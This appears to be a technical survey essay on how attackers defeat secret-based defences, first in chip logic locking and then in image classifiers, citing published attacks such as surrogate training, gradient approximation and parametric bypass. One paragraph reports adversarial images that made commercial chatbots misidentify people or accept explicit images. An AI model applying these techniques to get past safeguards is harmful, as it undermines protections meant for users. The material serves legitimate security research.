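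Simple probability shows why such an attacker is hard to keep out. A key that is wrong on more than 1 percent of inputs has less than a 0.99^N chance of matching the chip on N random inputs. A 64-bit lock has at most 2^64 such keys, so the chance that any of them matches on all N inputs is below 2^64 × 0.99^N. For 5,000 inputs, this is less than 1 in 300. A key that fits 5,000 answers is therefore almost certainly right on at least 99 percent of inputs, however the designer built the lock. The attacker still has to find such a key, and a lock can make that slow.

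Designers tried combining a point-function lock with an older one whose wrong keys cause many errors. Shamsi, Meade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Approximation Resiliency of Logic Locking and IC Camouflaging Schemes*, explain that they did so because none of the newer locks caused enough errors on its own. But an approximate attack can solve the older lock and leave only the point function, whose errors are rare. *Threats on Logic Locking* (2019) describes another attack, Double-DIP, that does the same. When Double-DIP finishes, the older lock's key bits are guaranteed to be correct.

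Shen (2017) compared several approximate attacks, including AppSAT and Double-DIP, on circuits with known error rates and concluded that they were "far away from closing the gap". A chip with a low average error rate may also be of little use to a pirate if the errors fall on inputs that matter. But some applications can tolerate fairly frequent errors. *Algorithmic Obfuscation for LDPC Decoders* (2021) examines circuits that repair errors in transmitted data, and reports that existing locks could not effectively degrade the circuits' performance even with a wrong key.

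### Removing the lock or correcting its errors

A factory can also change the circuit. In a removal attack, the attacker finds the locking gates in the netlist and cuts them out. Point functions are easy to spot because their output is almost always 0. If each of 16 inputs to a tree of AND gates is 1 half the time, the output is 1 only once in 65,536 cases. Guin and Subramanyan describe an attack that estimates the probability that each wire is 1, working forward from the inputs. The attacker looks for a wire where this probability is extremely low, disconnects it and puts a constant 0 in its place.

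A bypass attack leaves the chip's lock in place and corrects its errors. The attacker picks two wrong keys and uses a solver to find the inputs for which they give different outputs. With a SARLock-style lock there are only two such inputs, and the attacker tests them on a working chip to see which one the first key gets wrong. The attacker then loads the first key and adds a small circuit that detects that input and flips the output, which makes the chip correct on every input. This is practical only when a wrong key causes few errors, as with point-function locks.

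The attacker's goal determines which of these methods is useful. *Hardware-Efficient Compound IC Protection with Lightweight Cryptography* (Aksoy, Munir and Akleylek, 2026) distinguishes between overproduction and piracy. A factory that has overproduced locked chips needs a key that works in them, while a pirate who wants to manufacture the design again can remove the lock first and needs no key.

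To stop attackers from removing the lock, designers changed the original circuit so that it gives wrong outputs on certain secret inputs, and added a separate unit that corrects these errors when it has the right key. An attacker who cuts out the unit is left with a faulty circuit. However, the software that turns a design into gates often leaves traces of the secret inputs. Patnaik, Limaye and Sinanoglu (*Hide & Seek*, 2022) used these traces and other structural clues to attack 14 locking schemes that had mathematical proofs of security, nine of them previously unbroken. They recovered the key for each of 30,000 locked circuits. The proofs covered attackers who query the working chip, but not those who also study how the lock is built.

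Adding a strong cipher doesn't necessarily help. Aksoy and colleagues attacked a lock that feeds its key into AES, a widely used encryption algorithm, and uses the 128 output bits to control XOR and XNOR gates. Because the message that AES encrypts is fixed, the correct key always produces the same 128 bits. The attacker finds the wires where AES joins the rest of the circuit, removes AES and treats the 128 bits as the key of an ordinary lock. The distinguishing-input attack then finds values that work, so the attacker recovers the original design without knowing the AES key.

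The overproducing factory would still need an AES key that produces working values for those bits. If the lock uses 256-bit keys, about 2^128 of them should produce any given 128 output bits, but the factory would have to attack the cipher itself to find one. So this lock could protect against overproduction but not against piracy.

In *Evaluating Structural and SAT Attack Resilience in Cryptographic Dynamic Logic Locking*, Tambe, Lodge and colleagues (2026) found a similar weakness in STREAMLOCK, which masks a chip's outputs with pseudorandom bits that change on every clock cycle. A wrong key corrupts about half the output bits. The usual distinguishing-input attack fails because it assumes that the same input always produces the same output. But the circuit behind the masks is intact, so an attacker with the netlist can take the correct signals from the wires just before the masks.

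Tambe and colleagues moved the masks to wires inside the circuit. In their largest test circuit, an attacker who doesn't know where the masks are would have more than 10^45 possible sets of wires to search. An attacker who knows the locations can still undo the masks by working through them in the right order. Moving the masks also did not stop a solver from recovering the key in circuits wide enough to expose many pseudorandom bits at once. Tambe and colleagues therefore limited each clock cycle to seven different bits, and with that limit the solver ran out of time. They say the result makes the attacker's search harder but does not prevent an attack absolutely.

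### Requirements and surviving locks in 2026

Researchers now often define a successful attack by what the key does. *On Oracle-Guided Random Circuit Learning via Stochastic Boolean Satisfiability* (Ahmed and Shamsi, 2026) sets the attacker the goal of finding "some key" that gives the same outputs as the correct one on all inputs, or on all but a small fraction ε of them. *Cross-Layer Roots of Trust* (Karimian, 2026), a survey, says that nominal key size alone is not a meaningful guarantee and calls for tests of query resistance, errors under wrong keys, clues in the circuit's structure, approximate recovery and physical exposure of the key.

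Designers still sometimes count possibilities that an attacker never has to search. SCONE, a 2025 scheme, adds inputs that it calculates from the existing ones. A circuit with inputs x1, x2 and x3 might gain x1 XOR x2 and x2 XOR x3. Five inputs have 32 possible combinations, but only eight can occur here, because the first three inputs determine the other two. Saha, Nabeel and colleagues (2026), in *Security Analysis for SCONE Logic Locking*, proved that such XOR formulas never increase the number of valid input combinations. When the chip calculates the extra inputs, they could also recover the exact formulas, and did so in every circuit they tested. They proposed replacing the XOR formulas with non-linear ones, and the modified lock withstood the attacks they tried.

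Aksoy and colleagues also report that their own design resists known attacks. It combines a lightweight cipher with a lock that builds errors into the original circuit, and hides the connections between the two. In *Logic Encryption* (2025), Karn, Mankali and colleagues instead encrypt the circuit's logic itself. These results are recent, and Patnaik and colleagues show that a lock can survive for years before someone breaks it.

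Thornton proposes reporting how many keys an attacker still cannot rule out. This is more informative than the key length, but a large number doesn't mean that the lock is secure. For one published circuit with a 32-bit key, 100 random queries ruled out no keys. A solver then took three seconds to find ten queries that ruled out all but about 23 million keys. It proved that the remaining keys were all equivalent, so the attacker could use any of them.

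Another circuit from the same family was much harder to attack. The solver took 35 minutes to find the first useful query, which ruled out only about 6 percent of the keys, and it reached its time limit before finding a second. But all 4.3 billion keys had again given the right output on each of 100 random queries. A pirate who could tolerate occasional errors might not need to attack this lock, since any key would probably work well enough.

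## 2013 to 2020: image classifiers that hid their gradients

An image classifier usually has no key, but its owner can keep its weights private, so users can only send it pictures and read the labels. Between 2013 and 2020, researchers proposed many classifiers that also hid their gradient, a list of numbers that attackers use to decide how to change each pixel. Attackers got past both kinds of secrecy with substitutes, either by training a rough copy of the hidden classifier or by computing a gradient from a simplified version of it.

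### The gradient as a guide

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, showed that deep neural networks can mislabel an image after a change that people can hardly see. These altered images, called adversarial examples, could also fool a second network trained on different images.

To find such a change, an attacker needs a measure of how wrong the classifier is, usually the loss, which is high when the classifier gives the correct label a low probability. The gradient of the loss has a number for each pixel, which is how quickly the loss would rise if that pixel became brighter. The attacker brightens each pixel whose number is positive and darkens each one whose number is negative. Anyone who has the weights can compute the gradient efficiently by backpropagation, which developers also use to train networks.

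Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into an attack with a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

Here x is the image, L is the loss and ε is the largest change the attacker may make to any pixel. The sign function keeps only whether each number in the gradient is positive or negative, so every pixel moves up or down by ε.

Small changes to many pixels can have a large effect because they add up. Suppose a classifier multiplies each of 784 pixel values by a weight of 0.1 or −0.1 and adds the results. Changing one pixel by 0.1 moves the sum by 0.01, but changing every pixel by 0.1 in the direction the gradient gives moves it by 7.84. Changes of the same size in random directions mostly cancel, and typically move the sum by about 0.28.

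Goodfellow and his co-authors tried the attack on MNIST, a collection of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1. With an ε of 0.25, one network misclassified 89.4 percent of the altered digits. Later attacks usually take many smaller steps and compute a new gradient after each one.

An attacker without the weights can't calculate the gradient. Even for an attacker who has them, the gradient is no help if the designer has built the classifier to make it zero, random or misleading. The standard attacks fail in both cases, and many designers took this as evidence that their classifiers were hard to fool.

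### Training a surrogate

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, attacked classifiers that returned only a label. They started with 100 or 150 pictures of digits, had the target label them, and trained a surrogate network on those labels. They then shifted each picture slightly in the direction that raised the surrogate's score for its label, had the target label the new pictures, and trained the surrogate again. Each round doubled the collection, so six rounds turned 100 pictures into 6,400. The choice of pictures mattered, since surrogates trained on random noise learned nothing useful.

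One target was a network that the online service MetaMind had trained on 50,000 MNIST digits. Papernot and colleagues never saw its design or weights. They trained one surrogate from 150 MNIST images and used its gradient to make adversarial examples, and MetaMind's network misclassified 84.24 percent of them. For another surrogate, they started with 100 digits that they had drawn on a laptop trackpad. This surrogate misclassified a third of ordinary digits, yet 78.72 percent of its adversarial examples still fooled the target. So a surrogate did not have to classify digits well, as long as it responded to changes in the image in roughly the same way as the target.

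Classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google took fewer queries to fool. After 800 queries, Amazon's model misclassified 96.19 percent of the adversarial examples and Google's misclassified 88.94 percent. The surrogate in both cases was a logistic regression, a much simpler model than a deep network. Amazon's documentation revealed that its model was also a logistic regression, which probably helped, but Papernot and colleagues never found out what Google used. With 2,000 more carefully chosen queries, they raised the figure for Google to 97.72 percent. Papernot and two of his co-authors reported in *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) that deep networks and logistic regressions could both serve as surrogates for every type of model they studied except decision trees.

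Other designers added a detector to recognise and reject adversarial examples. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, broke ten such detectors. One design gave the classifier an extra label for adversarial examples and trained it on samples of them. On MNIST, it caught 98.5 percent of attacks by someone who didn't know the defence existed.

Carlini and Wagner then considered an attacker who knows how the detector works but has neither its parameters nor its training data. They split the MNIST training images in half, trained a protected network on each half, and made adversarial examples using full access to one network. These fooled the other network 98 percent of the time. The average distortion (the straight-line distance between the original and altered images, treated as lists of pixel values) was 5.3. The same attack on undefended networks also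 succeeded 98 percent of the time, with an average distortion of 5.1.

An attacker without the weights had to distort images more. With full access to the protected network, Carlini and Wagner needed an average distortion of only 2.26. Lacking the weights added about as much distortion on unprotected networks, so almost all of the increase came from the missing weights rather than the detector.

A detector that reads a classifier's inner layers did somewhat better, as only 84 percent of examples made for one copy fooled another. Carlini and Wagner raised this to 98 percent by pushing the examples further past the point where the first copy changed its answer, which took 28 percent more distortion. For a third detector, which compares each image with the training data, they gave the defender 95 percent of the data and the attacker the other 5 percent. The attack worked as well as it did with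 full access.

### Why examples transfer, and when they don't

An adversarial example transfers when it also fools a model other than the one used to make it. Goodfellow and colleagues explain this by the fact that the attacker's direction only has to point less than 90 degrees away from the target's gradient. Suppose the target and the surrogate, which is the attacker's own model, each have 784 weights of size 0.1, and the signs match for only 60 percent of the pixels. Changing every pixel by 0.1 in the direction that raises the surrogate's sum still moves the target's sum by about 1.57, more than five times the typical effect of random changes of the same size.

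Goodfellow and colleagues argue that models trained for the same task tend to learn similar weights, and so share many such directions. When a deep network and a much simpler linear classifier both misread an adversarial example, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6 percent of the time. The deep network and a strongly non-linear model agreed on only 54.3 percent of their shared errors. Goodfellow and colleagues conclude that similar linear behaviour explains a significant share of transfer, but not all.

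Transfer is much less reliable when the attacker makes the smallest change that works. *Are Accuracy and Robustness Correlated?* (2016) reports that such examples transferred less often on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, than in earlier results on MNIST. In *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021), Katzir and Elovici trained one surrogate and 100 targets that differed only in their random starting weights. On average, an example that barely fooled the surrogate fooled 8 percent of the targets for MNIST and 36 percent for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs of ten kinds of objects.

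Katzir and Elovici conclude that an attacker who must not fail, such as someone trying to get past face recognition at an airport, would not rely on transfer. This is a good argument when the attacker has a single attempt and no access to the target. But Carlini and Wagner showed that a little more distortion can make transfer far more reliable, and many attackers can try their images on the target beforehand.

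Transfer still works against commercial systems. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) altered images using public CLIP models, which match pictures with text. They then sent the images to chatbots that can read images, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 and Grok 4.2. In hundreds of attempts to make six such models misidentify a person or accept explicit images, success rates ranged from 22 to 100 percent. They deliberately used basic methods that were about ten years old. They add that earlier work found transfer unreliable for images meant to make a model break its own rules, but much more consistent for images meant to make it misrecognise what they show.

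### Gradients that lead nowhere

Adversarial training adds correctly labelled adversarial examples to a model's training data. Papernot and colleagues trained an MNIST network this way with changes of up to 0.15 per pixel, then attacked it with changes of 0.3. A one-step attack using the network's own gradient fooled it 10.12 percent of the time, but examples made with a surrogate model fooled it 38.54 percent of the time. An attacker with full access should never do worse than one without it, so the network's gradient must have been misleading, a problem called gradient masking. When Papernot and colleagues trained the network with changes of 0.3, the surrogate's examples worked only 1.31 percent of the time, because the network itself had become harder to fool.

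In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner study defences whose design necessarily spoils the gradient, and describe three ways this can happen. A step such as rounding can make the gradient zero or undefined, random choices can make it different every time, and a very long calculation can make it vanishingly small or enormous.

Suppose a classifier rounds every pixel value to one decimal place before labelling the image. Values of 0.42 and 0.421 both become 0.4. A tiny change therefore doesn't affect the loss, so the gradient is zero.

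Backpropagation has a forward pass, which computes the output and the loss, and a backward pass, which computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. The attacker keeps the rounding in the forward pass but in the backward pass replaces it with the identity function, which leaves its input unchanged. If the loss rises with the rounded value, the attacker now gets a positive gradient instead of zero and raises the pixel by, say, 0.05, from 0.42 to 0.47. The new value rounds to 0.5, so the change reaches the classifier.

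Athalye and colleagues call this backward pass differentiable approximation. The stand-in can be any smooth function that behaves roughly like the real step. They found that using the stand-in in the forward pass too worked far worse or not at all. In the rounding example, an attacker who ignored the rounding in both passes might stop at 0.44, which the real classifier still rounds to 0.4.

The defence called thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. Its designers reported that a classifier using it labelled 50 percent of CIFAR-10 images correctly under their strongest attack, which could change each pixel by up to 0.031, or about 8 of the usual 256 brightness levels. Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 0 percent with an attack that replaced the jumps from zero to one with smooth ramps. The designers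 had reported 80 percent when they combined the encoding with adversarial training, but the new attack reduced that to 30 percent, which is worse than adversarial training achieves alone.

Some defences make random choices, which act as a secret that changes with every query. One resizes each image to a random size and places it at a random position on a blank background, which allows 12,528 combinations. Athalye and colleagues broke it without having to guess which combination would come next. At each step, they computed the gradient for several random draws and followed the average, a method called expectation over transformation. The resulting image fools the classifier under nearly all the combinations. The designers had tried an attack on a small fixed set of combinations, which left 32.8 percent accuracy, and had dismissed a broader one as "computationally impossible". The averaged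 attack reduced accuracy to 0 percent, even though Athalye and colleagues counted an image as a success only if the classifier got it wrong ten times out of ten.

Another team rebuilt images from randomly chosen patches of clean pictures. They considered it "particularly crucial" that attackers could not know the random choices. Athalye and colleagues combined averaging with a stand-in for the rebuilding step, and again reduced accuracy to 0 percent. The designers replied that the defence might be stronger if the attacker did not know exactly how the rebuilding worked. Other researchers later tried transformations controlled by secret keys.

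Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed to withstand an attacker with full access but offered no mathematical proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the team broke six of these completely and one partly. The partly broken defence replaces each image with a similar one from a generative network, and the attack on it succeeded only 45 percent of the time. The other two defences used adversarial training, and their claims held up. The stronger of the two, which had no hidden part, still labelled 47 percent of CIFAR-10 images correctly when the attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.031.

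### Thirteen defences in 2020

Designers responded by testing their defences more carefully. The share of new defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 13 recent defences from leading conferences, chosen to represent a range of ideas. They got past all 13, though in some cases they only reduced accuracy to below what the designers had claimed.

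One of these defences deliberately destroys the gradient. In each layer of the network, it keeps only the largest values and sets the rest to zero. Tiny changes to the image alter which values are kept, so the loss changes in jumps, and the gradient is informative only up to the next jump. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 random variations of the image at each step of their attack. This reduced accuracy under attack from the claimed 13.1 percent to 0 percent. A version with adversarial training fell from 50 percent to 0.16 percent, so the defence had made adversarial training worse.

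The designers of that defence had also attacked it with examples from independently trained copies, which they considered the strongest attack available without access to the model. Tramèr and colleagues disagree, saying that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time and so can't refute a claim of 50 percent accuracy or less. The higher rates that Papernot and colleagues achieved were for simple digits, with pixel changes about ten times as large. Transfer works best when the attacker can turn the target into a nearly identical model that is easier to attack, and Tramèr and colleagues point out that the backward-pass substitute does this.

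The other defences failed for different reasons. The designers of one group of networks had tested it with attacks that stopped after ten steps. Taking more and larger steps cut accuracy from 48 percent to 10 percent, and repeated attempts with a second method cut it to 0. A detector that checked how noise affected the classifier's scores missed every image made to produce scores like those of an ordinary picture from another class. In another defence, an unstable calculation at the end of the network had ruined the gradient. Tramèr and colleagues removed that calculation and adjusted their attack, and accuracy fell from 57 percent to below 5 percent.

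No single attack would have worked on all 13 defences. Many designers had tested their defence with an attack that broke an earlier one, but had not adapted the attack. Tramèr and colleagues therefore concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated" and that a tester has to work out what each defence depends on. They used only well-known techniques, and their attacks were consistently simpler than the ones the designers had tried. They did not claim that the ideas behind the defences were worthless. Two versions of a defence built from adversarially trained detectors kept some accuracy, which fell from 30 to 11 percent in one and from 55 to 37 percent in the other.

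### Signs of a hidden gradient

Athalye and colleagues recommend checking for signs that an attack has failed because of a bad gradient: one large step works better than many small ones, random changes succeed where the gradient fails, or an attacker without access to the model does better than one with it. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training showed the last sign in its designers' own tests. The model kept 80 percent accuracy under their attack with full access, but only 67 percent on examples transferred from another model.

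Another way to check an attack is to allow very large changes. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the attacker may change each by 0.5, every image can become the same grey square. No classifier can then do better than guessing, which for ten equally common labels means 10 percent accuracy. One of the 13 defences from 2020 still had a reported accuracy of nearly 40 percent at this setting, which showed that its designers' attack was not working. They had written that accuracy dropped rapidly to near 0 as the changes grew, and had taken this as evidence of real robustness.

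Averages can also mislead testers. Suppose one attack fools a classifier on half of the images and another fools it on the other half. Each attack leaves 50 percent accuracy, but an attacker who can try both will succeed on every image. Athalye and colleagues therefore advise scoring each image by the attack that works best on it. They also ask designers to state exactly how large a change the defence withstands and what they assume the attacker knows, and to release the code and the trained model. All 13 teams in the 2020 study had published their code or supplied it on request. Designers who change a defence after testing it need to design a new attack for the new version.

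## 2018 to 2022: image classifiers with secret keys and secret signatures

Defenders who hid the gradient still had no information that an attacker with full access lacked. From 2018, some researchers therefore borrowed the idea of a secret key from cryptography. Without the key, an attacker might be unable to compute a useful gradient, even if they knew the classifier's design, training data and weights.

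### The case for a key

Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy (2018), in *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks*, observed that attackers usually knew as much about a defence as its designer, or could easily find out. Following Kerckhoffs's principle, they sought to give the defender an advantage through a secret key. The key determines how every picture is scrambled before it reaches the classifier, both in training and in use. An attacker without the key doesn't know which pixel goes to which input of the network, so the gradient is of little help.

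The scrambling must not depend on the training data, because an attacker with the same data could learn it. Taran and colleagues also wanted the key to contain at least as much randomness as a picture, which rules out guessing. Every classifier should have its own key, so two self-driving cars would scramble images differently.

The simplest version puts all 784 pixels of a picture into a secret order. The tests used MNIST, a collection of small grey pictures of digits, and Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of pictures of clothes. Two standard attacks made an unprotected classifier mislabel 92 to 100 percent of the altered digits, while the keyed classifier mislabelled 9 to 18 percent. For clothes, the unprotected classifier mislabelled 61 to 100 percent and the keyed one 12 to 28 percent. The key also reduced accuracy on unaltered pictures, raising the error rate for clothes from about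 8 percent to about 11 percent.

Taran and colleagues saw that an attacker might try to replace the scrambling step with a trained "bypass". They thought training one would require seeing the scrambled pictures, so they required the system to run on a protected server or chip, where the attacker could submit pictures and read the labels but could not observe anything inside. They concluded that nobody could train the bypass.

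### Shuffling pixels in blocks

Shuffling all the pixels in an image destroys the local shapes that classifiers rely on. In tests reported in *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (AprilPyone and Kiya, 2020), a classifier protected this way recognised only 65 percent of ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures and 10 percent of ImageNet photographs. To avoid this, AprilPyone and Kiya had proposed shuffling pixels only within small blocks in a paper earlier that year, *Encryption Inspired Adversarial Defense for Visual Classification*.

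A block of 4 by 4 pixels contains 48 numbers, since each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. If p(i) is the i-th number in the block, the shuffled block has

p′(i) = p(α(i))

where α is a secret order of the n numbers, the same for every block. There are n! possible orders. For n = 48 that is about 1.2 × 10^61, far too many to try.

AprilPyone and Kiya assumed a stronger attacker than Taran and colleagues had, one who has the trained weights, the training data and the algorithm, and lacks only the key. The owner can replace the key by retraining the classifier. Their attacker guesses a key, shuffles a picture with it, computes an adversarial change to the shuffled picture, and reverses the shuffling. With changes of up to 8/255 (8 brightness levels) per value, this lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 91.55 to 89.66 percent. The adversarially trained classifier in their comparison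 kept 46 percent accuracy under attack.

In the second paper, AprilPyone and Kiya added two other keyed transformations. One, called bit flipping, inverts half of the 48 numbers in each block, so that bright becomes dark, and the key decides which half. The other replaces half of the numbers using an encryption table. Each has 48!/(24! × 24!) possible patterns, or about 32 trillion.

They then tried harder to find the key. Guessing at random, with up to 20,000 queries, led to attacks that succeeded less than 5 percent of the time against any of the three. Next, they searched for the pattern that the key produces instead of the key itself. They started from a random pattern, swapped two positions at a time, and kept a swap whenever the classifier labelled more of a batch of 128 pictures correctly. Ten rounds of this take at most 11,280 swaps. The resulting attack succeeded 77.76 percent of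 the time against bit flipping, but only 3.70 percent against shuffling and 3.27 percent against the encryption table.

Bit flipping and the encryption table have equally many patterns, so the number of patterns can't explain why the attack broke one and not the other. The search works only if accuracy improves as the guess gets closer to the secret pattern. A random flipping pattern is already correct at about half of the 48 positions, whereas a random order puts only one number in the right place on average, so the search probably had a much better starting point with bit flipping.

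AprilPyone and Kiya pointed out that the search works only for an attacker who has the weights. They also averaged gradients over 30 guessed keys, and trained substitute classifiers with keys the attacker chose. Neither attack succeeded more than 6.5 percent of the time against any of the three transformations. In all of these tests, however, the attacker used a key or a pattern that some key could have produced, and never tried a different kind of front end.

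The tests also excluded attackers who can query the working system. AprilPyone and Kiya ran attacks that rely only on queries, but they scrambled the attacker's pictures with the attacker's own key. A company that offers a keyed classifier online would normally hold the key and scramble each submitted picture correctly, so its customers could estimate gradients from the answers without the key. *Ensemble of Models Trained by Key-based Transformed Images for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) acknowledges that such attacks are possible and proposes that several classifiers with different keys vote on each label.

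### LINAC and 100,000 wrong keys

Rusu, Calian and colleagues (2022), in *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Implicit Neural Representations*, designed a keyed transformation that is much harder to imitate than a shuffle. They called it LINAC, for Lossy Implicit Network Activation Coding. It processes each picture in four steps:

1. Create a small neural network whose random starting weights come from the key.
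2. Train this network to predict the colour of each pixel in the picture from the pixel's position. The key also sets the order in which it sees the pixels.
3. Stop after ten passes over the picture, when the predictions are still imperfect.
4. Ignore the predicted colours. For each pixel, read off the 256 numbers in the network's middle layer and give those to the classifier.

The key is a 64-bit number that seeds the random choices. The defence trains a small network for each picture, always starting from the same weights, so similar pictures produce similar numbers and a classifier can learn from them. The defended classifier labelled 93.08 percent of ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. Training these networks roughly doubles the computation needed to run the classifier.

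Rusu and colleagues gave the attacker the algorithm, the training data and the classifier's weights, but not the key. Like AprilPyone and Kiya, they did not let the attacker query a working copy of the classifier that held the true key.

The researchers first tested whether other keys would work. They drew 100,000 keys at random and, for each one, measured the classifier's accuracy on 100 test pictures transformed with that key. The average accuracy was about 30 percent and the highest was 57 percent. With so few pictures per key, chance can shift a result by several points, so the best key's true accuracy may be lower than 57 percent.

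A 64-bit key has about 1.8 × 10^19 possible values, so the search covered a tiny part of them. It still gives some evidence about how common equivalent keys are, because if one key in 20,000 had worked as well as the true one, the search would have had a better than 99 percent chance of finding at least one.

Next, Rusu and colleagues trained ten complete LINAC classifiers with the ten best wrong keys, and used them as surrogates. They scored each picture by the attack that worked best on it, and applied two limits on the size of the change. The L∞ limit allows every colour value to change by up to 8/255, so a picture with 3,072 values can move a straight-line distance of about 1.7 from the original. The L2 limit is considerably stricter, because it caps that distance at 0.5. Against all ten surrogates together, LINAC kept 76 percent accuracy under the L∞ limit and 83 percent under the L2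 limit.

Other surrogates worked better. Rusu and colleagues changed LINAC to output the small network's reconstruction of the picture instead of its middle layer. The reconstruction is close to the original, so an attacker can use the identity function as a stand-in when computing the gradient. Ten such surrogates cut accuracy to 51 percent under the L∞ limit and 72 percent under the L2 limit. A single adversarially trained classifier with no key cut it to 39 and 72 percent, and all 23 surrogates combined cut it to 37 and 68 percent.

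### Training a replacement for the keyed step

Rusu and colleagues then stopped looking for keys. The attacker has the classifier's weights, and the classifier works well when it receives correctly transformed pictures. So the attacker can train a new front end that turns ordinary pictures into something this classifier labels correctly. They called the method Parametric Bypass Approximation, or PBA. Despite its name, it doesn't do without a substitute for the secret. It trains one:

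ψ* = arg min over ψ of E[ L( f(h_ψ(x)), y ) ]

Here x is a training picture, y is its correct label, f is the defended classifier, L is the loss, and h is the new front end, with adjustable weights ψ. E means the average over the training data. The attacker keeps f frozen and adjusts only ψ to minimise the average loss, using standard methods for training networks.

The attacker then computes adversarial examples for f(h(x)), as if that were the real system. With the stand-ins of Athalye and colleagues, the attacker still had to run the real step forwards, which is impossible without the key. PBA avoids this by using the trained front end both forwards and backwards.

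PBA needs only labelled pictures and the classifier's weights, not the scrambled pictures that Taran and colleagues had argued were necessary to train such a bypass. Their system is therefore safe from this particular attack only while its weights stay hidden. AprilPyone and Kiya explicitly let the attacker have the weights.

Rusu and colleagues attacked block shuffling using a single linear layer as the front end. Each number it outputs for a block is a weighted sum of the numbers in the original block. They started from a layer that leaves the picture unchanged and trained it for 300 passes over the data. A layer for blocks of 48 numbers has only 2,304 weights.

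A linear layer can reproduce any shuffle exactly, and it can also represent steps between shuffles. Suppose a block has only two numbers, a and b, and the secret key swaps them. An attacker who searches among keys can only compare "swapped" with "not swapped". A linear layer can output 0.9a + 0.1b and 0.1a + 0.9b, which is a tenth of the way to a swap. If that lowers the loss slightly, the attacker knows to move further towards the swap. With 48 numbers in a block, the layer has 2,304 weights, and the gradient shows which way to adjust all of them at once. AprilPyone and Kiya's search had also used the classifier's performance as a guide, but it could only make whole swaps.

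The trained layer broke block shuffling completely, as the last column for each limit shows:

| Defence | Accuracy on ordinary pictures | L∞: transfer | L∞: PBA | L2: transfer | L2: PBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block shuffling | 97% | 21% | 0% | 69% | 0% |
| LINAC | 93% | 37% | 35% | 68% | 61% |

The transfer columns give the accuracy after the best attacks with surrogates. A tester who used only these attacks would have reported 69 percent accuracy for block shuffling under the L2 limit, higher than the figure for LINAC. Rusu and colleagues describe PBA as the only known attack that completely defeats the defence within its own threat model.

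Changing the key would not have helped much. The owner has to retrain the whole classifier for each new key, while the attacker only has to retrain one small layer.

### An accurate substitute that was not enough

The front end that replaced LINAC was a single convolutional layer with 7,168 adjustable values. It computes 256 numbers for each pixel from the colours in a 3 by 3 neighbourhood. With this layer, the frozen classifier labelled 95.35 percent of test pictures correctly, compared with 93.08 percent with the true key.

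Anyone who wanted to use a stolen classifier to sort photographs would therefore not need the key, because the trained layer works better for this than the real secret. The trained layer is not enough for an attacker who wants adversarial examples. Attacks reduced the substitute system's accuracy to 0 percent, but when Rusu and colleagues gave the same altered pictures to the real system, it still labelled 35 percent correctly under the L∞ limit and 61 percent under the L2 limit.

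PBA trains the substitute only to label the training pictures correctly. The substitute may therefore respond to small changes differently from LINAC, and the attacker can't check this without the key. Suppose both systems label a picture correctly, but the real system changes its answer when the left edge gets brighter, while the substitute changes its answer when the right edge does. An attacker who follows the substitute's gradient will brighten the right edge and fail to change the real system's answer. The substitute's higher accuracy is also a sign of a mismatch, since it means the two systems must disagree on at least 2 percent of the test pictures.

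Rusu and colleagues plotted the boundaries at which each system's answer changes around five test pictures. The boundaries with the trained layer were much smoother than those with LINAC, and were sometimes nearer to the picture and sometimes farther away. Rusu and colleagues suggest that these differences may explain why LINAC often withstood the attack. Block shuffling did not have this protection, because a linear layer can behave exactly like the real shuffle.

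Papernot and colleagues had already found the reverse, an inaccurate substitute whose adversarial examples usually worked. A substitute's accuracy on ordinary inputs is therefore a poor guide to whether it will help an attacker in this task.

LINAC's resistance comes from both the key and the information it discards. When Rusu and colleagues trained the small networks for 100 passes and used their output layer, the networks reconstructed the images precisely. An attacker could then treat the transformation as if it did nothing, and the defence offered no robustness.

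The remaining 35 percent is also an upper limit, because Rusu and colleagues report the transfer attacks and PBA separately, and an attacker who used whichever worked on each picture would probably do better. They claim only that LINAC hinders the attacks they tried, not that the classifier is robust. Adversarial training, which uses no secret, had kept more accuracy under nearly the same L∞ limit in the tests by Athalye and colleagues, although the attacks differed.

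It is unclear whether anyone has broken LINAC since. A front end more complex than a single layer would be an obvious next attempt, although fitting the training pictures better would not guarantee a closer match to LINAC's boundaries.

### One key for every device

Designers have continued to use block shuffling. In *Efficient Key-Based Adversarial Defense for ImageNet by Using Pre-trained Model*, MaungMaung, Echizen and Kiya (2023) wanted to give every phone or car its own keyed classifier, so that adversarial examples made for one device would fail on the others. Training a large classifier from scratch for each device would take too much computation, so they took a public vision transformer, trained on about 14 million pictures, and retrained it on shuffled pictures with a different key for each device.

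They did this in two ways. Full retraining adjusts all 87 million weights. A method called LoRA, which needs less computation, freezes the original weights and trains about 1.4 million additional ones. The resulting ImageNet classifiers were 82 to 83 percent accurate with full retraining and 80 to 81 percent accurate with LoRA.

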